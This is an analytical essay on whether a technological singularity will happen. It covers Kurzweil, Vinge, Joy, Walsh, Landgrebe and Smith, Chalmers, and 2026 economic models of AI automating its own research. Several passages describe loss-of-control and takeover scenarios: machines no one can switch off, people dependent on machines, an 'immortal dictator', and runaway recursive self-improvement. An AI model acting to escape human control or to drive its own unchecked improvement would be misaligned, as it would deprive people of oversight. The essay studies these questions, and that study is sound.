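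Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on its first assumption. If improvements get harder to find, so that doubling computing power takes four times as much knowledge, the feedback still operates, but computing power grows by only the same amount every year. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. The twentieth-century record supports him for computing, but it is little evidence of whether intelligence would grow in the same way. Vinge took the possibility of a stall more seriously. Kurzweil's argument makes continued growth likely for some decades, but it does not show that a singularity is inevitable.

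### Three moods

Kurzweil was cheerful about this, although he did not expect people to stay in charge. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and that people would lose the illusion that they could switch the machines off. This didn't frighten him because he thought the new civilisation would still be human, with an intelligence descended from human minds and merged with them. People who chose to remain unenhanced would see the superhuman minds as "transcendent servants", and serving them would take only a trivial part of those minds' power.

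Kurzweil wasn't certain that it would go well. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". That allows for a risk of nearly 50%, which is higher than many pessimists would estimate. Kurzweil's cheerfulness seems to come from how much he valued the possible benefits.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible and might not be the worst outcome, since larger systems could use human-like minds as single-minded components. Even the kindest version made him uneasy. People would live indefinitely, but a mind that lives that long has to keep growing, and he doubted it would have much fellow-feeling with the person it used to be. He admitted he would sometimes rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. David Brin (1998), another science-fiction writer, took a gentler view in his comments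 on Vinge, comparing people to parents who want their children to do better and still find it poignant to imagine them living almost like gods.

Joy became alarmed in 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him arguing with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots could not be conscious. Until then, Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction.

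Joy came to worry about two dangers that didn't depend on who was right about consciousness. The first was that people would become dependent on machines. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes he condemned but whose reasoning he thought had some merit. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide", even though the machines never seized power. The second was that a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might replicate itself and spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

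Joy accepted that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every eighteen months, so his alarm did not depend on the faster growth that Kurzweil expected. They disagreed more about whether humanity would survive. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, but Joy thought it likely that a person copied into a machine would no longer be human in any sense that we understand, and that the robots would not be our children. If Joy was right, the merger would gradually make humans extinct.

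### Can people give up something inevitable?

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This can work only if a singularity isn't inevitable. Joy asked whether people had already gone too far to change course and answered, "I don't believe so", so he did not hold the strict view that a singularity is only a matter of time. He was forecasting what would happen if people carried on as they were.

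Joy's best evidence that relinquishment is practical was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed later. The United States had realised that such weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so developing them would create new threats to itself. This precedent is evidence against Vinge's claim that a ban merely gives someone else the lead.

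It isn't strong evidence, though. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and secretly ran a huge weapons programme anyway. Germ weapons also have no customers outside the military, whereas Joy conceded that companies were pursuing robotics, genetics and nanotechnology for profit. He also conceded that inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale. And he pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely, which makes his remedy harder.

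An early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil also opposed relinquishment, but he usually defended Joy's view that the dangers were feasible. When a Nobel laureate told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would require a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said that this progress would take only 25 calendar years.

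Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought that people were still free to set the initial conditions. People who are sure that the singularity will happen can try to delay it or make it safer without contradicting themselves, though they can't expect to prevent it.

### Vinge's deadline in 2023 and 2026

In the body of his essay, Vinge wrote that greater than human intelligence would be created within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, and the forecast failed. ChatGPT was already popular, but nobody had built a machine that was more intelligent than humans in Vinge's sense. Even two years later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote only that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". Vinge's abstract makes a weaker prediction, that the technological means would exist within thirty years, and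 a defender could argue that the methods of 2023 may turn out to be those means.

His wider range runs to 2030, so it could still prove right. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) that AI was beginning to automate research, but that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. One of the signs Vinge had said to watch for was the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, and the evidence for it was mixed. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people.

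### Who holds the position now

About a year before announcing that the singularity had arrived, Altman opened his 2025 essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He doesn't define the event horizon, but Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

In Altman's essay, the singularity happens "bit by bit", as wonders become routine and people then expect them. He says the exponential curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is true at every point on such a curve. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's gain always equals the present level, so someone in 1950 could have described the view in the same way. The shape of the curve therefore can't show that anyone has passed an event horizon, and Altman needs other evidence for that.

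Kurzweil's singularity is closer to this gentle version than Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) suggested in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, which contrasted the two and described Kurzweil's as an unmistakable break. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that mathematically there is no rupture, and that growth only looks like one to people with our present limits. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) called the singularity a "future period", not a moment. Altman is closer to Kurzweil than to Vinge, who thought the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye".

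Altman admits that someone still has to solve the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi welcomed Altman's essay but thought it was meant to reassure people that everything would be fine. Zvi thought that by default it would not be.

Musk made his announcement in January 2026, on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. "We have entered the technological singularity," he said, describing it as a point of no return that would lead to extraordinary abundance (LaPresse, 2026). Within weeks he made a more modest claim, writing that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). His record is a reason for caution. In 2024 he predicted human-level AI by 2025, and when it didn't come he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). A point of no return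 is also a weaker claim than superintelligence, since people could hardly go back to life without electricity either, and nobody calls electricity a singularity.

Others at the top of the industry choose their words more carefully. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", according to Axios. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people "might soon" be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. He thought it would take hubris or insanity to believe that this carried no risk, but he also called the technology one of the best ways for the species to advance. Because he wrote "might", his statement fits the view that the singularity is possible better than the view that it is only a matter of time.

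Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives announcing the singularity had defined it, so he tried several definitions. If it means technology beyond human control, it hasn't happened, because people can still switch the systems off. If it means Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, that hasn't happened either. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, current AI falls short, since it could manage at most two of ten tasks that Marcus had set as a test of matching the best humans. He thinks superintelligence most likely won't come this decade, but he doesn't claim that it never will.

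## Walsh, Landgrebe and Smith: the case that it will never happen

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, argued in 2016 that machines will probably become more intelligent than people, but that their intelligence probably won't then grow at a runaway pace. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim, which is much harder to defend. They argue that no machine will ever match a person, so runaway growth cannot begin.

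### Walsh: superhuman machines without a runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, which puts it between 2046 and 2056. A singularity, as he defined it, goes further. A machine becomes able to redesign itself, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon passing ours by orders of magnitude. He called this improbable but not impossible, so strictly speaking he belongs with Thorstad at the low end of "possible".

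Some people expect runaway machine intelligence because computers are so much faster than brains. Walsh replied, adapting an example from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. People need years of training as well as fast neurons, and it isn't clear that faster hardware can replace the training. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, adds that progress in AI also requires new algorithms and mathematics.

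The dog argument works well against anyone who counts only calculations per second. It works less well against a machine that can already do research, since a competent researcher who thinks a thousand times faster will get much more done. But that researcher would still have to wait for experiments. If a two-year project is half thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only shortens it to just over a year.

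Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a special point on the scale. Copernicus and Darwin had shown people that they were less special than they thought, and he expected AI to do the same. He asked whether a machine would have to pass the intelligence of the average person or of the smartest person ever before the runaway began. A believer in the singularity can answer that the threshold is the ability to do the work of improving AI. People currently do that work, so something should change once machines can do it, whatever else they are good or bad at.

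Walsh thought this answer assumes its conclusion, because nobody has shown that people are intelligent enough to design a machine that could take over the designing. He was right about that in 2016. But he granted that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, so he was only arguing against placing it at the human level without a reason.

Walsh put more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being good at getting better. Chalmers had written that if machine learning produces human-level AI, people will probably soon improve the learning algorithm and get something beyond human level. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning, which still relied on human effort to advance. People also find it much easier to get better at a task than to get better at learning,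 and IQ scores rose only slowly over a century.

The best reply is Good's point that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Unlike a speech recognizer, a program that writes and tests machine-learning code helps with that task. AI was beginning to automate research by August 2026, as Axios reported, so Walsh's observation about deep learning is out of date. His distinction still matters because this help might be too weak to sustain runaway improvement, and only measurement can settle whether it is. The comparison with IQ is less persuasive because people cannot copy their brains and edit the copies.

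### Gains that keep shrinking

Walsh's most precise argument is about diminishing returns. Most AI systems so far had made easy gains at first and then slowed down, which he thought helped explain the overconfidence of many early researchers. If each redesign adds half as much as the one before, self-improvement fades out, and a system that starts at level 1 never gets past one doubling:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

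The arithmetic is right, but Walsh offered the halving only as an example, and the ceiling depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink.

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Ceiling, if the first gain is 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the starting level |
| 90% | 6 times |
| 99% | 51 times |

Shrinking gains don't even guarantee a ceiling. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes more than twelve thousand redesigns to reach level 10. A sceptic therefore has to show that returns diminish fast enough to impose a ceiling, and Walsh had only the general record of AI projects as evidence.

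It is also unclear what doubling intelligence would mean. Walsh raised this problem, pointing out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but he assumed that some reasonable scale exists. Without one, a doubling could be the gap between two good chess players or between a mouse and a person.

Returns can also diminish because the subject gets harder. Walsh quoted Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his co-author Mark Greaves, who called this the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow the study of the mind in particular. A believer would reply that science has coped with harder problems by adding researchers, and that copying a program is far cheaper than training a person. Neither side can say in advance which effect will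 be stronger.

### Ceilings, and problems that stay hard

Walsh's last two arguments are about limits. Physics sets some of them, such as the speed of light. Others emerge from complicated systems in ways nobody would have predicted. Walsh gave the example of Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in a human social group. Intelligence might have a limit of this kind too.

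Intelligence might have a limit, but Walsh admitted that there is no reason to think humans are close to it, and little reason to think it is far above them. A limit a million times higher than human intelligence would not prevent anything that people fear or hope for. Dunbar's number is also an awkward example, because people who can each keep up with perhaps 150 others have built states of a billion.

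The other limit comes from the theory of computation. For some problems, the work grows so quickly with the problem's size that faster computers hardly help. If a computer can just manage to check every possible order for a van's 20 deliveries, one a million times as fast could manage only 24. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case, however long it runs.

Superintelligence would not change any of this. But Walsh noted that these results mostly concern the worst case, and that AI often uses shortcuts that give good answers to problems nobody can solve perfectly. The limits also apply to people. A machine could be far better than we are at planning deliveries, or anything else, without ever finding a perfect plan.

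### Landgrebe and Smith: minds that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith want to show that the singularity cannot happen. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, they list Walsh's arguments and complain that these show only that it might not. Their target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that equals human intelligence or copes with the human world about as well as people do. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against such AI, and Simon (2023) found its main argument original.

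In simplified form, the argument has four premises:

- The only way to engineer AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
- An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

If all four are true, AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith add that the singularity would then be impossible too, because a machine trying to build a more intelligent one would at first need help from people, and only an AGI could persuade them and complete such a complicated project.

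Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its behaviour with the context and has no fixed set of possible states. They think the obstacle would prevent machines from matching even the intelligence of crows. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that overcoming the obstacle would take a bigger discovery than calculus.

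The mathematical core is a property called ergodicity, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. In the gamble, each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average across players grows by 5% a round, so if a great many people start with £100 each, they will have about £265 on average after 20 rounds. But a player who wins ten rounds and loses ten will have

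£100 × 1.5¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ £35

A few very lucky players pull the average up while most lose money. The gamble is therefore non-ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much messier way. Machine learning is mathematically guaranteed to perform well only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. They argue that people keep producing situations that no earlier data represent, so the guarantee never applies.

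The gamble is non-ergodic, yet the sums above describe it exactly, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is much simpler than a real complex system, but then their argument has to rest on the extra complexity. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a machine will fail, since people often manage when they meet something new, and they have no guarantee either.

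### Practical or mathematical impossibility?

Many people would object that the brain is a physical object and that computers can simulate physical objects. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and agree that the brain obeys the laws of physics. But they reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the initial state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

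That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle, but it weakens their original claim. They now say only that people cannot obtain the model of a complex system, not that the system is uncomputable once someone knows its dynamics. In the book they had claimed mathematical impossibility, and their examples included the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can do that even with perfect information, whereas being unable to measure 10²⁶ particles is a practical obstacle, though a huge one.

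William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, had already made a similar complaint. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) pointed out that Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly refer to "known" or "existing" types of mathematical model, and that even if all of those fail, future types might not. They say there are three types of computable logic, but he named three more. He also noted that the main textbook they use on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

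Rapaport's other objection is more damaging because it doesn't depend on new mathematics. He distinguishes emulation, which means doing something the same way as the original, from simulation, which only has to give the same results. AGI requires only simulation, and its results only have to fall within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that comes with a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

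Samuel's checkers program beat him without any model of his brain, which is a small counterexample to the idea that only emulation will work. Landgrebe and Smith would say that checkers has fixed rules, as they say of Go, and that the open world is different. They would be right, but engineers can build an imperfect model and find out how well it copes with the open world, so the first premise looks like the weakest of the four.

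### Van Rooij's theorem and Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Another attempted proof uses complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast that no realistic computer could finish it. The result holds only "without additional assumptions on the class of models", according to an account of a talk by van Rooij on the Dutch-studies site Neerlandistiek (2024).

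In the learning task, the computer is given situations paired with what people did in them, and it must find a reasonably short program that picks a suitable behaviour more often than guessing would. If 10 out of 100 possible behaviours suit a situation, guessing works 10% of the time, and the program has to beat that by more than a vanishingly small margin. This is easier than matching people closely, so if it is intractable, matching people closely must be too.

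The proof shows that a machine able to do this could also solve a problem that is known to be hard. The data in that problem are strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label. The task is to tell whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. A learning machine would make this easy, because one could give it the data and check whether it returns a program that beats the coin. Since the problem is hard, no efficient learning machine can exist.

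Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. The strings in the hard problem can follow almost any pattern, but human behaviour follows particular ones, such as the rules of chess in records of people playing it. A machine might learn from human behaviour and still fail on strings scrambled by a cryptographic function. The proof therefore shows only that no machine can efficiently learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

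Guerzhoy also showed that the proof would rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like intelligence" is replaced with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. Yet neural networks have classified those photographs successfully since 2012. The same proof would even imply that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

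A defender might repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is that hard to learn, because people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and a machine could learn the behaviour more easily if it saw the intermediate steps. If the data left out a secret key, no machine could learn to predict the coded messages, but that would show little about intelligence. A sound proof would also need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the built-in biases of each learning method, since some networks are especially suited to photographs.

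Guerzhoy seems to have refuted this proof. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and learning human-like intelligence from data may still be intractable.

### Which predictions have failed

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made the riskiest prediction. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, they argued that AGI requires mastery of human dialogue and that no machine could achieve it. They said that dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, that it varies too much for training data ever to be sufficient, and that speakers leave too much unsaid. They expected machines to cope only in "highly restricted contexts". Their standard for success was a machine that could talk with people about an open-ended variety of topics without the people having to make special efforts because it is a machine.

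By 2026 people were having conversations of roughly this kind with ChatGPT and its rivals every day. The forecast about restricted contexts was wrong, and there was evidently enough data for machines to make a great deal of progress. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has mastered dialogue "in its full generality", because they can count any odd mistake as evidence. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) kept the chapter on why machines will not master human language.

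In 2026 they turned to the tests that AI companies use to show progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best systems had scored nearly 80%. In February OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because these had been in the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which its designers built to prevent this, leading models scored only about 23% when it came out in 2025.

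These findings support the sceptics less than they may appear to. Leaked answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder tasks. Later models have scored much higher on it than 23%. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a broken test doesn't show that the ability is absent and that the audits don't vindicate their thesis.

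They do make one new, testable prediction, which is that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. Results so far do not favour it. They acknowledge that models make measurable, though more modest, progress on tests designed to prevent leaks. Clark's examples in October 2026 included AI systems proposing solutions to old mathematical problems, and if those solutions are new as well as correct, they cannot have been in the training data.

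Benchmarks can't test other sceptical arguments. No test score can show how close intelligence is to its ceiling, and an undecidable problem will stay undecidable however well machines do. Good results short of AGI itself can't refute the claim that AGI will never exist. Perfect scores on every test wouldn't refute Walsh either, because he predicted superhuman machines. This makes the arguments hard to refute, but also of little use for predicting what machines will be able to do in ten years.

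### What the sceptics conclude about fear

Landgrebe and Smith present the impossibility of AI ruling the world as a reason not to fear it. Their subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and their foreword tells readers to relax. The University at Buffalo's press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), contrasted the book with Musk's 2020 warning that AI would surpass people within five years and become an "immortal dictator".

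If Landgrebe and Smith's proof worked, it would rule out the superintelligent dictator but not Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner without any general intelligence. They quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worries more about software that isn't smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on human institutions. In their 2026 essay they blame AI-written code for failures in business software and give outages at Amazon that March as an example. People who have heard that machines will never rule the world may watch less carefully for the damage that machines can do even when they understand very little.

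Walsh was less reassuring, although he thought that without a singularity the effects of AI might be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists predicted. His argument does not rule out superhuman machines, and even one that stopped at a single doubling might be hard to control. He ended by urging people to start planning at once, because even quite limited AI was likely to change the nature of war. He has also campaigned against autonomous weapons.

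## Chalmers in 2010 and the researchers' paper of 2026: the case that it is possible

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines far more intelligent than people will exist within centuries, unless something stops their makers. Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems could soon set off such an explosion by taking over AI research. Their 20 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Both arguments are conditional and depend on whether better machines are also better at designing machines. By 2026 economists had begun to estimate this from data.

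### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had complained that he refused to define these terms in an earlier talk. With the definitions in place, the argument has three premises:

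1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise has the proviso that no "defeater" gets in the way.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey laws, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Landgrebe and Smith's objections apply mostly to the emulation argument. The argument from evolution leaves open how people will build AI, though Chalmers admitted that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat.

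John Searle, the philosopher whom Joy heard arguing with Kurzweil, thinks that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but in 2010 he avoided the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. People can already create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers noted that getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Emulating a brain has a similar drawback, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. However, people can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms. He thought people would either start with a method they could improve in this way or find one soon afterwards. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning,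 which makes this premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

The third premise is Good's argument in a more careful form. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers and can therefore design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself. If each new machine can do the same, 49 such steps will produce a machine more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. This argument assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

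Chalmers considered this thesis the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or each gain may be smaller than the last, as Walsh later argued. More intelligent systems may also not be better designers. But the thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers showed that the argument works even if intelligence is not a single, measurable thing, as many people doubt it is. The argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first. If better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability may explode. Whether scientific ability then explodes too depends on how closely the two are linked. Chalmers thought such a link was more plausible for science than for happiness.

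Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His premise said only "within centuries", an outer limit he deliberately set late to make the premise easier to defend. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in a commentary, took the argument to mean that superintelligence would not come in the lifetime of anyone alive (Prinz, 2013), which is a stronger claim than any Chalmers made.

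### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers used the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He divided defeaters into two kinds. In a motivational defeater, the people or machines that could take the next step don't want to, perhaps because they think a singularity would be bad. In a situational defeater, they want to but circumstances prevent them, as when a nuclear war destroys the laboratories. A government ban could be a situational defeater for a researcher who wants to carry on and a motivational one for a society that has chosen to stop.

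Chalmers did not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater. If he had, his conclusion would have been a tautology, that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, because if they are steep enough, the machines lack the ability to design much better successors and the third premise is false. He admitted that the line is blurry in some cases, such as a shortage of resources.

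Someone can therefore doubt a singularity either by rejecting one of Chalmers's premises, as Landgrebe and Smith do, or by accepting all three but thinking it unlikely because they expect governments to prevent it. Chalmers didn't estimate how likely defeaters are, and said that facts about AI alone cannot rule them out. Thorstad fairly counts him among the main philosophical defenders of the singularity hypothesis, but Chalmers didn't claim that a singularity is only a matter of time, because he allowed for people choosing not to go ahead.

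### How much can anyone reasonably believe?

In a blog post from about the same time, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen assigned a range of probabilities, rather than one estimate, to each step in a similar chain. He asked how high or low someone could set each probability without claiming to know more about minds and computers than anybody does. Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of a singularity.

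| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| Rapid self-improvement far beyond the human level | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| A transformation of the world beyond recognition | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1.2–51% |

Nielsen thought that anyone outside the widest range was probably overconfident. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100% certain of a spelling were right only 80% of the time. By his arithmetic, someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 99% must give the three steps an average probability of about 99.7% each, and someone who puts it at zero must be certain that at least one step will fail.

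A reader objected that the result depends on how many steps one counts. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing, because the probabilities of its two parts multiply to give the probability of the whole. He was right about probabilities, but the reader had a point, because the ranges people estimate depend partly on how finely they divide the problem. If someone splits the last step in two and cautiously gives each part 20–90%, the range for that step widens to 4–81%, and the lowest estimate for a singularity falls from 0.2% to 0.04%.

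In *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), the science-fiction writer William Hertling similarly compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely. Multiplying such uncertain factors can't settle what to believe, but it can show which one most needs better evidence. By 2026 this was probably Nielsen's second step, rapid self-improvement.

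### A model of the feedback loop

Economists describe the balance between better AI and harder problems with r, the number of doublings in AI capability that one doubling of research effort yields.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that doubling their capability also doubles the research effort. In the simplest version of the model, the doubled effort adds capability 2^r times as fast. The next doubling is also twice as large a step, since going from 2 to 4 adds twice as much as going from 1 to 2. Each doubling therefore takes

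2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 1.15 times | the same | 0.87 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
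| Time for infinitely many doublings | infinite | infinite | 7.7 years |

At r = 1.2 growth is hyperbolic, and all the doublings together take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. At r = 0.8 growth slows but never stops, and capability still rises a thousandfold in 20 years. In 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam argued, in the posts that prompted Hertling's reply, that AIs would not "ascend in the blink of an eye". If r is below 1, Naam is right about the speed, but machines could still far surpass people within a lifetime.

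The best estimates of r that Chan and colleagues found come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the range that implies explosive growth. But the 90% ranges are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only one of them excludes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated what the average of these estimates would mean. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If each doubling took 76% as long as the last, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at the present pace would take five weeks. With the simple formula and r = 1.2, the same acceleration would take about 31 months, so a small difference in r would greatly change how much time governments have to prepare.

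The true r could be lower than these estimates. They come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, and some of the progress credited to research may have depended on that extra power. The true value could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements companies make after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting authors of published papers. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, not on anything like a tenfold acceleration.

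In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord also studied how long AI needs to go once round the feedback loop, from one system to the next. He showed that growth can't head to infinity at a fixed date unless this time quickly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without heading to infinity at a fixed date, a possibility he thinks other researchers have neglected.

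In the r = 1.2 column, the eleventh doubling would take 3 months, about as long as a large training run takes now, and the thirtieth would take less than a week. If every doubling had to wait for a new three-month run, the growth rate would stop rising after the eleventh and growth would continue as an ordinary exponential, at sixteenfold a year. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from the start, but they don't know how far this can go.

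### Was the loop sustaining itself in 2026?

The model assumes that AI does all the research, which was not the case in 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

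The jump from 1% to 26% in five months is remarkable, but it doesn't show how much faster research became. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest, or smaller if AI took the easiest tasks or people spent much of the time they saved on checking its work.

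*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several direct reports of AI's effect on productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with that model, gave a figure of roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues find the sizes hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear. In tests, the models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they fail most complex debugging tasks.

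Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They multiplied three quantities:

- how much a given increase in research effort improves the efficiency of AI algorithms
- how much an increase in AI capability adds to research effort
- how much more efficient algorithms raise AI capability.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

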